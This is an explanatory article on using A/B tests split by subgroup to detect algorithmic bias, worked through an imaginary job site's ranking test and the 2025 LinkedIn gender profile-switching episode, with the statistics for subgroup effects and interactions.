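# A/B tests on subgroups of users as a way to detect algorithmic bias

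## How an online controlled experiment works

An A/B test, or online controlled experiment, measures how a change to a website or app affects its users. The platform randomly assigns users to either the existing version (the control) or a changed version (the treatment), records the outcomes in both groups, and compares them. Platforms run these tests mainly to decide which changes to keep. An analyst can also split the same data by gender, race or country to check whether an algorithm serves some groups worse than others.

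"Algorithmic bias" here means systematically worse treatment or outcomes for a group of people when an algorithm makes or shapes the decision. Worse treatment might be a list of lower-paid vacancies, and a worse outcome might be fewer interviews. "Systematically" means that the pattern recurs and holds across many people, so it isn't just bad luck. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it misses the true value in the same direction on average, so an experiment can be unbiased in this sense and still reveal algorithmic bias.

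On an imaginary job site, a ranking algorithm chooses the order in which members see vacancies on the jobs page. The team in charge has trained a new algorithm that it expects will lead more members to apply. The team runs a test because such expectations are often wrong. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only about a third of the ideas that teams tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve.

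### Assigning members to a ranking

The team has to pick a unit of randomization, which is what it assigns to one version or the other. If it randomized sessions, a member could see the new ranking in the morning and the old one in the afternoon, and an application that evening couldn't be attributed to either. Randomizing devices is a little better, but someone with a phone and a laptop counts as two people. Sites without a login often have to randomize this way because they recognize visitors only by a browser cookie. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* recommends cookies only for short tests, since a user who clears them may be assigned to the other group on the next visit.

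The job site's members log in, so the account is the natural unit to randomize, but even an account can be too small. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new way of ranking candidates for recruiters on the job platform Indeed. The test randomized whole employers, because one employer may have several accounts and could otherwise have seen both rankings.

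The assignment must be random but also repeatable, so that a returning member gets the same ranking as before. Large platforms achieve this with a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any text into a number with no visible relation to the text. Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022), in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe the procedure at the shopping app Wish, which in outline runs as follows:

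1. Join the experiment's identifier and the user's identifier into one string.
2. Hash the string, and reduce the result to a number between 0000 and 9999.
3. Use the first two digits to determine whether the user is in the experiment at all.
4. Use the last two digits to determine which version the user gets.

Suppose a member of the job site draws 0737. If the experiment admits 10% of members, it includes everyone whose first two digits are below 10, so this member is in. With an even split, members whose last two digits are below 50 see the old ranking, so 37 puts this member in the control group. If the experiment admitted only 5%, this member would be out. Raising the share from 5% to 10% adds new members without moving anyone already in the experiment. A second experiment has a different identifier, so the same member draws an unrelated number in it. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent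 Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta's advertising tests follow much the same steps, with a random value (a "salt") attached to each test.

Random assignment is easy to get wrong. Wish's earlier system hashed each user twice with a function called FNV, once to decide whether to admit them to the experiment and once to choose their version. The two hash values depended on each other, so the split between versions differed from the planned one (a sample ratio mismatch). Users in the control group of one experiment were also more likely than chance to be in the control group of another. Li and colleagues discovered the fault with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same product, so there can be no real difference between them. The new procedure fixed both problems with two other hash functions, but with FNV it fixed only the sample ratio mismatch.

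### Exposure, metric, duration and rollout

Many members in the test will never open the jobs page, so the new ranking cannot affect them. If one in ten opens it, an effect of 0.4 percentage points among those members shrinks to 0.04 points across everyone assigned, while the other nine still add random variation. Platforms therefore log exposure, the moment when a user reaches the part of the product being tested. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein, 2014) describes a system built at Facebook that logged exposure automatically whenever the application looked up a user's version. The job site counts members from the first time they open the page. The version cannot influence whether they open it that first time, because they have not yet seen either one.

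Some changes appear only in response to what a user does, which makes exposure harder to log. When Microsoft's search engine Bing tested a box with weather forecasts, the first analysis found no effect because few users had searched for the weather. The engineers could identify the users in the treatment group who saw the box, but nobody in the control group had seen it. Bing therefore had to work out whether the box would have appeared for each control-group search and flag the searches where it would have, a practice Microsoft calls counterfactual logging.

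The team then chooses a metric, the recorded outcome it will compare. Clicks arrive quickly and in large numbers, but a member can click on a job and then lose interest. Hires are what job seekers want, but they are rare and slow to happen. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) reports two field experiments that analysed clicks, applications and hires. Researchers randomly assigned 18,947 job seekers in the first experiment and 30,973 in the second to recommendation lists from different algorithms. All were registered with France Travail, the French public employment service.

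A badly chosen metric can improve when the product gets worse. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a search engine judged by its short-term share of searches, which rises when worse results force people to search again. They recommend sessions per user instead, reasoning that satisfied people come back. The job site chooses the share of exposed members who apply for at least one job within two weeks. It also tracks guardrail metrics, such as page speed and complaints, which the new ranking should not worsen.

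The team fixes the two weeks in advance. If it checked every morning and stopped at the first favourable result, it would have fourteen chances to mistake random variation for an effect. Kohavi and Longbotham advise running a test for at least a full week, to cover the weekly cycle, and including enough users to give it adequate power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, puts the typical length of a test at between three days and three months. Social media companies sometimes need less than a week, while travel sites need much longer because their users book rarely.

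A gradual rollout limits how many members see a broken ranking before the fault is found. Microsoft describes starting at 1% of traffic and moving to 5% and then 10%, checking the metrics at each stage. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* gives 0.1% of people as the usual starting point for Search. The job site follows Microsoft's steps and starts its two-week count when it reaches 10%. Throughout, it keeps the split between the rankings even and changes only the share of members in the test. If it gave the new ranking to 10% of the test's users on weekdays and 50% at weekends, the treatment group would contain too many weekend visitors, and any difference between weekday and weekend users would look like an effect of the ranking.

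### Potential outcomes and the average effect

Statisticians define the effect of the new ranking by imagining two futures for each member. Let Yᵢ(1) be member i's outcome with the new ranking: 1 if the member applies for a job within the two weeks, 0 if not. Let Yᵢ(0) be the same member's outcome with the old ranking. The effect on that member is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the average treatment effect over all N members is

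ATE = (1/N) × Σ (Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)).

Nobody can compute this directly, because each member lives through only one of the two futures. The usual estimator puts group averages in place of the missing halves:

estimated ATE = mean outcome in treatment − mean outcome in control.

Without random assignment this substitution can fail badly. Kohavi and Longbotham mention that users of Microsoft's Office 365 who see more error messages are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. The errors do not win anyone's loyalty. Heavy users run into more errors and also have more reason to stay. The job site would meet the same problem if it let members choose the new ranking for themselves, since keen job seekers would probably be the first to try it. Its comparison would then mix two quantities:

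observed difference = average effect on those who chose the new ranking + (their mean Y(0) − the other members' mean Y(0)).

The bracket is the gap that would have existed anyway. Random assignment makes it zero on average, because the hash does not depend on how keen a member is or on any other trait, including those the site never recorded. The members with the new ranking are also a random sample of all members, so the average effect on them estimates the average effect on everyone. Random assignment therefore lets the team say that the ranking caused the difference, provided there is no interference, meaning that one member's version does not change another member's outcome. Interference is a real concern when members compete for the same vacancies.

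### From raw counts to a decision

After two weeks, the job site has 100,000 exposed members in each group. In the control group, 12,000 members (12.0%) applied for at least one job, compared with 12,400 (12.4%) in the treatment group. The estimated average treatment effect is 0.4 percentage points. The lift, which is the effect as a percentage of the control average, is 3.3%.

A different random split of the same members would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from split to split:

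SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀),

where s² is the variance of the outcome in each group and n the number of members. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is p(1 − p), with p the share who applied. So

SE = √(0.124 × 0.876/100,000 + 0.120 × 0.880/100,000) ≈ 0.00146,

or about 0.146 percentage points. The estimate is 0.4/0.146 ≈ 2.7 standard errors above zero.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the new ranking had no effect. Here it is about 0.006, which is below the 0.05 threshold the team had agreed to use for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.11 to 0.69 percentage points. Intervals built this way contain the true effect in 95% of experiments. The interval is usually more informative than the p-value because it also shows how small the gain could be, in this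 case about a tenth of a point.

The probability that the ranking is useless also depends on how plausible an effect was to begin with, so a p-value of 0.006 does not mean that this probability is 0.6%. Microsoft once tested a change to how its Edge browser stores some data internally, which users should not have been able to notice, and a key measure of engagement fell with a p-value of 0.01. In such cases, its analysts compare the same two groups in the period before the test to see whether the random split had produced groups that already differed.

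Real results are often less clear than the job site's. In Indeed's test, the share of suggested candidates whom employers kept rose by 7.07% (95% interval: 5.0% to 9.1%), and the rate at which job seekers applied rose by 5.68% (95% interval: 0% to 11.0%). Wang and colleagues call the second result "directionally positive", and an interval that touches zero supports little more than that.

The job site's guardrail metrics are steady, and the team launches the new ranking for everyone. A significant result does not automatically lead to a launch. Participants in a workshop convened by Sigerson and colleagues described estimated effects as one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside costs and benefits that the metrics do not capture.

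### What an average can conceal

The average treatment effect is an average over people, and the effects on those people can differ in sign. Kohavi and Longbotham cite a change to a page's code that works in most browsers and makes the site unusable in an old one. The many who gain can outweigh the few who are shut out. The job site's counts, split by gender, have the same character:

| | Applied, old ranking | Applied, new ranking | Difference |
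|---|---|---|---|
| All members | 12,000 of 100,000 (12.0%) | 12,400 of 100,000 (12.4%) | +0.4 points |
| Men | 7,200 of 60,000 (12.0%) | 7,920 of 60,000 (13.2%) | +1.2 points |
| Women | 4,800 of 40,000 (12.0%) | 4,480 of 40,000 (11.2%) | −0.8 points |

The overall figure is the weighted sum, 0.6 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.4. Perhaps the new ranking favours vacancies far from home, and women on this site apply for those less often. The team calculated the overall figure correctly, but the change it launched as a result leaves 8 fewer applicants among every 1,000 women.

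The team can find this out without another experiment. The hash did not depend on gender, so the women with the new ranking are comparable with the women with the old one, for the same reason the two full groups are. The team only needs to know which members are women and repeat the subtraction for them.

That is why the many tests platforms already run look like an easy way to find algorithmic bias. Sigerson and colleagues put the number at 10,000 to more than 100,000 a year for platforms with over 10 million monthly users, and cite hundreds of thousands for Meta. Microsoft ran just over 10,000 a year at the time of *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Experimentation Platform* in 2018. *Case studies from a methodologist on an experimentation platform*, slides by Cosgrove of Microsoft's experimentation team, now gives more than 100,000. Google ran 16,871 experiments on live Search traffic in 2023.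 It advertises over 700,000 for that year, but most of those were quality tests in which paid raters judged results.

Companies that check for bias do not necessarily use these tests to do it. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a real experiment like the job site's, in which LinkedIn split members evenly between an existing and a new system for recommending jobs. Total applications rose by 1.5%. Before the release, LinkedIn's engineers had checked for fairness by gender, seniority, location and urgency of job search, but they did this offline, by comparing how accurately the model predicted applications in each group. A model can predict equally well for men and women and still lead to different results for them when it is used to rank the jobs they see.

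In *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020), other LinkedIn researchers had argued for using the experiments themselves to assess the impact of products and algorithms on people, as well as the properties of the algorithms. They analysed thousands of the company's tests. LinkedIn later built a platform called Every Member for this kind of monitoring, and *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (2022) argues that any experimentation system should make such monitoring a priority.

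## What an experiment on an algorithm can and cannot say about discrimination

The job site's new ranking raised men's application rate by 1.2 percentage points and lowered women's by 0.8. Someone who calls this ranking discriminatory might mean that women now do worse than men, that the change harmed women but not men, or that the software uses a member's gender. Each of these claims needs its own comparison.

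| Question | What to compare | On the job site |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap: do the groups fare differently under the existing version? | Men and women who see the old ranking | No gap: 12.0% of each applied |
| Interaction: does the change affect them differently? | The effect on men and the effect on women | 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0 points |
| Blindness: does the algorithm respond to group membership itself? | The same member, presented once as a woman and once as a man | Unknown |

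The A/B test measured the gap and the interaction but did not show whether the ranking is blind to gender. The ranking may use the gender field, or it may ignore that field and favour vacancies far from home, and the counts would be the same in both cases.

### How the old gap becomes the new one

Call the groups A and B. Their average outcomes are A₀ and B₀ under the existing version and A₁ and B₁ under the changed one. Then

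A₁ − B₁ = (A₀ − B₀) + [(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)],

or, in words, new gap = baseline gap + interaction. On the job site this gives 0 + 2.0 = 2.0 points, which matches the final rates of 13.2% and 11.2%.

There the interaction accounts for the whole of the new gap, because men and women started level. Suppose that on another site 10 in every 100 members of group A get a job interview in a given month, and 6 in every 100 members of group B. The site tests a change, with one of these results:

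| Result of the test | Group A | Group B | Interaction | New gap | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on anyone | 10 → 10 | 6 → 6 | 0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Both rates rise by 10% | 10 → 11 | 6 → 6.6 | +0.4 | 4.4 | 60% |
| Group B gains more | 10 → 10.5 | 6 → 7 | −0.5 | 3.5 | 67% |

When the change has no effect, the estimated effect is zero for each group and the interaction is zero, even though a gap of 4 interviews per 100 members remains. These zeros do not show that the system is unbiased, because an A/B test compares a change with the present system and cannot detect a flaw that both versions share. If neither version can process vacancies written in Spanish, for example, members who want those jobs lose as much in the control group as in the treatment group.

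Platforms routinely report relative results of this kind. *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*, a compilation by the social media software firm RecurPost, cites a 2026 paper in which LinkedIn's engineers tested a new model for ranking the feed, the stream of posts members see when they log in. Time spent rose by 2.10% compared with the previous model. Splitting that result by gender would show whether the new model is more uneven across genders than the old one, but it would not reveal any bias that both models had learned equally from members' past behaviour.

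To expose a flaw that both versions share, the platform needs a comparison version that lacks it. LinkedIn already lets members sort their feed by date, without personalization, and it could assign that order to a random group. Comparing members who chose it themselves would bring back the self-selection problem. A feed sorted by date favours people who post often, so even this comparison would not measure the personalized ranking against a neutral standard.

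The other two results show why the sign of an interaction is a poor guide to fairness. When both rates rise by 10%, both groups gain but the gap between them widens. When group B gains more, the gap narrows, but an analyst who looked only at the effects would report that the change favours B and miss that its members still get a third fewer interviews.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The result in which both rates rise by 10% also raises a question of scale. In interviews per 100 members, group A gained 1 and group B gained 0.6, so the change helped A more. In lift, they gained equally. The relative version of the identity multiplies where the absolute one adds:

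new ratio = old ratio × (1 + lift for B) / (1 + lift for A).

Here that is 0.6 × 1.1/1.1 = 0.6, so on this scale nothing has changed.

The two scales can give opposite results. If A's rate rises from 10 to 11 and B's from 6 to 6.8, the gap widens from 4 to 4.2, but B's rate rises from 60% to 62% of A's. Two analysts could truthfully report opposite changes in inequality from the same counts. This cannot happen when the groups start at the same rate, as they did on the job site, because the larger absolute gain is then also the larger percentage gain.

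Relative comparisons also depend on which outcome the analyst counts. With equal lifts of 10% in interviews, the share of members who get no interview falls from 90% to 89% in group A and from 94% to 93.4% in group B. That is a relative fall of 1.1% for A and 0.6% for B, so the relative changes are no longer equal. The absolute gap is the same size for either outcome. It also converts directly into a number of people, so it is the safer scale to report first when the outcome matters to those affected. Lift is useful for comparing metrics of very different sizes, but a reader needs the baseline rates beside it.

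### What a baseline gap leaves open

The control group in any A/B test already provides an estimate of the baseline gap between men and women. Random assignment does not identify the cause of that gap, because it makes only the treatment and control groups comparable. Men and women may still differ in experience, working hours or habits, which may account for part of the gap, and the algorithm may account for another part.

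*Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?* (2025), a study of German professors' online visibility, found no overt gender discrimination by search and retrieval algorithms, but small, consistent differences between men's and women's visibility. The study does not attribute these differences to algorithms alone, because outdated publication lists, common names and different levels of online activity probably contributed.

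Outsiders can often measure a baseline gap without the platform's help, though they first have to decide what an equal result would look like. Behzad, Devic and colleagues did this for LinkedIn's Talent Search, which ranks members for recruiters. They collected search results for many occupations and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* compares each group's exposure with its share of the relevant population, and also examines the group that falls furthest short among the top results. The audit found that some groups were under-represented. Because it compares groups under one existing system, it can show a gap in exposure but not that the system uses anyone's gender or race.

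### Testing for blindness

Researchers tested employers and salespeople for discrimination long before they tested software. Their main tool is the audit study, a field experiment that presents a decision maker with people who differ in apparent race or gender but are otherwise as similar as possible. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, treats most audit studies as blindness tests, which try to find out whether a decision maker directly uses a sensitive attribute.

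The best-known example comes from the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004), who answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Some had names that American employers would probably take for white, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names they would probably take for Black, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call from the employer. An applicant would have needed about eight more years of experience to get the same advantage.

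Because the researchers chose the names, the applicants' real qualifications cannot explain the difference. It is less certain how employers interpreted the names. They may have preferred familiar names or inferred that Emily came from a richer family, and some may not have read the name. Bertrand and Mullainathan offered evidence against these explanations, but the debate has continued.

The test also misses discrimination by neighbourhood, because the paired résumés gave similar ones. An employer who ignored names but rejected everyone from mostly Black districts would have passed. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that the design probably understates how much irrelevant characteristics affect callbacks in practice.

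The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2018) objects to the usual reading of such experiments, that they compare two people who are "identical except for race". She argues that race is a social category made up of the meanings and relations that a society attaches to people, so a researcher cannot change it while leaving the rest of a person as it was. If the researcher holds constant the names, speech, schooling and neighbourhoods through which race operates, it is unclear what is left to vary.

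A 1995 study by Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman shows how this difficulty arises in practice. They sent 38 testers to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were of similar age and education, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did. Ayres and Siegelman did not try to remove differences in accent. One could call accent a nuisance that they failed to control, or part of what a dealer perceives as race, in which case removing it would have weakened the test. Statistics can't be used to decide between these views. Kohler-Hausmann questions what the $1,100 measures, but she still values audit studies because they prompt a sound moral judgement about how the dealers behaved.

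### Randomizing the procedure instead of the person

An experiment can avoid the objection by answering a different question. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a journal editor who randomly sends some papers to referees with the authors' names and others without. The papers come from real authors, and nobody has to construct a woman who is the same as a man in every other respect. The editor changes only the reviewing procedure, then groups the results by gender to compare its effect on papers by women and by men.

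An A/B test on an algorithm has the same form. The job site randomized the ranking and left its members as they were, including the differences in career and circumstances that go with being a man or a woman there. The subgroup effect of −0.8 points for women is therefore the effect on the women who actually use the site. Estimating it requires no theory of what gender is, and the estimate stays valid even if the software never infers anyone's gender.

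An A/B test comes closest to showing whether decisions depend on gender when the change being tested hides information about gender, such as by hiding names from recruiters or deleting gender from a model's inputs. If women's results improve, access to that information was hurting them. If their results don't change, the information may have been irrelevant, or the model may have recovered it from other inputs.

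Software also permits a stricter test of blindness to gender than any employer does. An engineer can run the same record through a model twice, changing only the gender field, and see whether the score changes. The comparison is quick and has none of the noise of a field experiment. Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies, however, because a record that reads "male" but lists a women's college and the captaincy of a women's football team describes hardly any real man. An unchanged score shows that the model does not use the gender field, but not that it would score a typical man and a typical woman alike.

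On a social platform, changing a profile's apparent identity can affect how people respond as well as how software does. The Journalist's Resource's *Economists studied racial discrimination in LinkedIn job networking. Here's what they found* describes a field experiment with more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles. Members who received connection requests were 13% less likely to accept them from Black men's profiles than from white men's. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built male-coded and female-coded bot profiles and recorded what YouTube recommended to them. The recommendations differed in their mix of political issues, ideological leanings and political figures or organizations. This experiment measures how the recommendation system, rather than other users, responds to the profiles, although the system itself has learned from human viewers.

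### The LinkedIn profile switches of late 2025

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began presenting themselves as men to test whether more people would see their posts. The idea grew out of an earlier comparison by the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who, as Rosseinsky recounts in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, asked two men to post the same content at the same time as they did. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts did far better. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, under 1% of her followers, while each man's post got several thousand impressions (times the post was displayed to a reader).

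Then came the profile switches. Dawn's *Women change pronouns, don fake moustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025) describes how women became "Simon" instead of "Simone" and asked AI tools to rewrite their posts in a more assertive style. The results they reported differ as much as the changes they made:

| Participant | What she changed | What she reported | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, wording of profile and of old posts | About four times as many impressions within a week | Telford |
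| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Reach up 244% | Dawn |
| Nicole Ratcliffe | Gender setting, name and photo, for 48 hours | Higher reach, even on posts with little engagement | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting a week later | 30,717 impressions for content that had earlier drawn fewer than 150 | Telford |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over three months | Rosseinsky |
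| Cass Cooper | Gender and apparent race | A sharp fall in reach | Telford |

Social Media Today mentions gains of up to 700%. Telford, who reviewed hundreds of posts and comments, also found women and men who had tried the switch and seen no meaningful change.

Cooper, who is Black, suspected that the white women who reported gains had not considered race. In Telford's account, her reach dropped drastically when she presented herself as a white man and dropped further when she presented herself as a Black man. Rosseinsky mentions only the Black male profile. If LinkedIn's software boosted every account marked as male, her reach should have risen. But her test lasted as little as a day for each profile and was no better controlled than the others, so it cannot establish that race reverses the effect.

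Most participants changed several things at once. Cornish had ChatGPT replace words such as "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth", so her gain could have come from the wording, the gender setting or both. A new name and photo may also change how readers react. Ayling's test, which she called "in no way scientific", changed only the gender setting, but it compared different months. Her topics, her audience and LinkedIn's algorithm could all have changed over the three months.

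Publicity is another problem, because a woman who tells her followers that she is now posting as a man gives them a reason to look at her posts, and Cornish's announcement went viral. The participants were also not a random sample, since people who see a dramatic change are usually more likely to post about it than people who see none.

Ordinary variation on LinkedIn is large enough to produce some of these numbers by itself. Walker (2025), in *You Are Probably Not Being Shadow Banned on LinkedIn*, found that his weekly impressions had fallen by more than 60% from the previous week six times by mid-May of that year. Recovering from a 60% fall takes a 150% rise. Carta's *Creating LinkedIn Content Right Now Is Weird* compares two posts by the same author, with no change of gender between them. One had 28,873 impressions and the other had 181,026, which is 527% more. Several of the women began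 their tests because their reach had been poor, which is when regression to the mean makes a rise most likely, whatever they change.

The joint posts by Gallop, Evans and the two men avoided the problems of timing and wording, but they compared only four people, and a large following built up over many years may include many people who no longer log in. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) applies the same idea to Bluesky, a social network where users can create their own feeds. It compares the ranks of posts with identical text in the same snapshot of the same feed, across 64,853 sets of posts. With so many sets, the peculiarities of a few users matter less. Users who post identical text can still differ in their history and audience, because nobody assigned the posts to them at random.

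### LinkedIn's reply, and what it leaves open

Sakshi Jain, LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, responded on November 20, 2025, in a post titled "Putting members first". Social Media Today quotes Jain as writing that LinkedIn's systems "do not use demographic information (such as age, race, or gender) as a signal" for visibility. Jain added that LinkedIn's teams had tested some of the members' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not influenced distribution. A spokesperson told Rosseinsky that changing the gender on a profile does not affect how the member's posts appear in the feed.

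This directly answers whether the system uses gender, and LinkedIn is in a position to know which fields its software reads. The women's results are too weak to contradict that answer. But a system that doesn't use gender can still give men and women unequal reach, because it can use signals correlated with gender.

Suppose a feed uses only the topic of a post. It shows each post about finance to 1,000 members and each post about social care to 500. Men write 70% of their posts about finance and 30% about care, and women the reverse. The average reach is then

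men: 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 850,

women: 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 500 = 650.

Changing the gender field has no effect, so the feed passes a blindness test, but the baseline gap of 200 remains. Suppose an update then shows finance posts to 1,200 members and care posts to 400. Men's average rises to 960 and women's falls to 640. The gap grows from 200 to 320, and the interaction is the additional 120. A woman who switched her setting to male and also rewrote her posts in the language of finance would see her reach jump, but only because of the rewriting.

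LinkedIn's real feed uses many signals that could work in this way. RecurPost lists those the company has disclosed, including the author's experience and skills, the content of the post and other members' engagement with it. Occupations differ in their share of women, and writing styles may differ by gender too. Engagement also reflects readers' own prejudices. If readers are quicker to like a post under a man's name and the ranking promotes posts that collect likes, the software spreads the readers' preference even without using the author's name. Tan and colleagues used a simple model based on collaborative filtering to reproduce the gender differences they saw on YouTube. This technique recommends what users with similar histories have chosen, and its basic form needs no gender data.

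That makes it plausible that signals correlated with gender lead to unequal reach on LinkedIn, but none of the participants' results demonstrates it. In its defense, LinkedIn cited the absence of a gender signal, and Jain said that the company also runs internal tests for whether one group is "systematically ranked lower relative to another" and whether women see more irrelevant posts than men.

How much such checks can reveal depends on what they hold constant. In the imaginary feed, men's and women's finance posts have equal reach, and so do their care posts. An analyst who compared posts only within each topic would report no disparity, even though the overall averages are 850 and 650. Neither Telford nor Rosseinsky gives figures from LinkedIn's checks or describes how the company made the comparison.

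People at LinkedIn had drawn this distinction years earlier. Fortune (2020) quotes the company's Guillaume Saint-Jacques as saying that treating people the same way can still leave their outcomes unequal. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2023) separates equal treatment by AI from equitable results of the product as a whole.

LinkedIn has since rebuilt the feed. According to the company's description, quoted by VentureBeat, the new ranking model uses more than a thousand of a member's past interactions but "never demographic attributes". LinkedIn also says it audits the model regularly for equitable treatment. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, reports that another model now selects posts from people a member does not follow. It relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model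 uses to represent the meaning of a text. Embeddings can also reflect style and occupation, so they may still contain information about gender even if the gender field is removed.

### A randomized test of the claims

A trial could separate the explanations by separately randomizing the things that the women changed together. For four weeks, volunteers would let a random draw decide the gender recorded in their profile, the name and photo that readers see, and the style of their posts. Each setting would have two values, so this factorial experiment would have eight combinations. Half the participants would have "male" in the gender field. Names, photos and styles would be balanced between the two halves, so the difference in reach between the halves would estimate the effect of the gender field alone.

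The trial would need a few further rules:

- Nobody announces the switch, and everyone posts on a schedule fixed in advance.
- Men take part as well, some of them listed as women. If their reach also rises, editing a profile may itself bring a boost.
- Enough Black participants take part for a separate estimate of the kind that Cooper's experience calls for.
- The organizers publish every result, including the cases in which nothing happened.

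Visible identity is the hardest part to vary because real followers know whom they follow. LinkedIn could instead hide names and photos from a random half of readers, as the journal editor does with referees.

The number of volunteers depends on the size of the effect. Impressions vary by multiples, so it makes sense to analyse their logarithms. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, each half of the trial needs roughly

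n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of log impressions and δ is the effect on the same scale. Take σ = 1, which means that participants' totals typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7. If the switch really multiplied reach by four, δ would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and n about 8, or perhaps ten to be safe with so small a sample. Twenty people would probably be enough to confirm the most striking claims. A 10% advantage (δ ≈ 0.095) would take about 1,700 people in each half, and no individual could notice it by watching her own statistics.

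Even a perfect version of this trial would not address Gallop's original complaint. She said her reach "fell off a cliff" during 2025 and connected the drop with a change in LinkedIn's algorithm. According to Telford, a LinkedIn vice president wrote that August that the company had recently brought large language models into the systems that classify and distribute posts. Changing profile settings cannot show whether that change reduced women's reach more than men's, which would be an interaction between the ranking system and the author's gender. LinkedIn could test for this interaction by randomly assigning readers to the old or the new ranking and counting, in each group, the impressions that went to posts by women and by men. The interaction could be large even if the gender field had no effect, in which case both Jain's statement and Gallop's complaint would be correct.

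Only LinkedIn can run that comparison, but outsiders could check the results. The petition *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn* demands an independent equity audit, and LinkedIn has given auditors access before. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit of 70 million feed-ranking events, in which LinkedIn ran the auditors' queries on its own machines and added random noise to the answers to protect individual members. That audit compared industries and studied job advertisements. The same arrangement could support a comparison by the post author's gender if LinkedIn's records of the experiment include it.

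## Measuring the effect on a group chosen in advance

On the job site, the new ranking raised men's application rate by 1.2 percentage points and lowered women's by 0.8, so the interaction was 2.0 points. All three figures are estimates, so the team needs their standard errors before it acts on them.

### Subgroup effects, interactions and their standard errors

To estimate the effect on a group, the team repeats the subtraction it made for the whole site, using only that group's members:

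estimated effect on group g = g's mean outcome in treatment − g's mean outcome in control.

The standard error is again √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀), with the variances and user counts taken from that group alone. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025) proves that under random assignment the estimated effect approaches the true subgroup effect as the sample grows, as long as the group has members in both versions.

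The characteristic that defines the group must be fixed before the test begins. Suppose the team defined "active members" by their activity during the two weeks of the test. The ranking could then change who counted as active, and the active members in the two versions would no longer be comparable.

Because men and women are different people, chance errors in the two subgroup effects are independent. The variance of the interaction is therefore the sum of the two effects' variances:

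SE of the interaction = √(SE for men² + SE for women²).

With 60,000 men and 40,000 women in each version, the job site gets these results:

| | Estimate (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on men | +1.2 | 0.19 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Effect on women | −0.8 | 0.23 | −1.2 to −0.4 |
| Interaction | 2.0 | 0.30 | 1.4 to 2.6 |

The interaction is 6.7 standard errors from zero, which rules out chance for practical purposes. Many analysts get the same interaction by regressing the outcome on the version, the group and the product of the two, then taking the coefficient on the product. If the analyst codes men as 0 and women as 1, the coefficient on the version is the effect on men, which readers can easily mistake for the effect on everyone.

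### "Significant for men, not significant for women"

Few tests give results as clear as these. Suppose a smaller job site has 10,000 members in each version, again 60% men, and that 12% of both sexes apply under the old ranking. Here are two results it might get:

| | Effect on men | Effect on women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar effects | +1.2 (p = 0.048) | +1.0 (p = 0.18) | 0.2 (p = 0.83) |
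| Opposite effects | +0.9 (p = 0.14) | −1.2 (p = 0.09) | 2.1 (p = 0.02) |

In the case with similar effects, the estimates for men and women are almost the same, but the women's result misses the significance threshold, mainly because there are fewer women. An analyst who tests each group separately will therefore report that the ranking works for men and not for women. The interaction is 0.2 points with a standard error of 0.96, so the data contain no sign of a difference. They don't establish that the effects are equal either, because the 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 2.1 points and includes an interaction as large as the one on the bigger site.

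The same habit leads to the reverse mistake when the two groups' effects have opposite signs. Neither effect is significant on its own, so the analyst reports nothing, even though the difference between the effects is 2.3 standard errors from zero.

*The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* (Gelman, 2005) compares two estimates, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, which is not significant. Gelman had recently seen a leading political scientist and a psychologist make the mistake of treating such estimates as significantly different.

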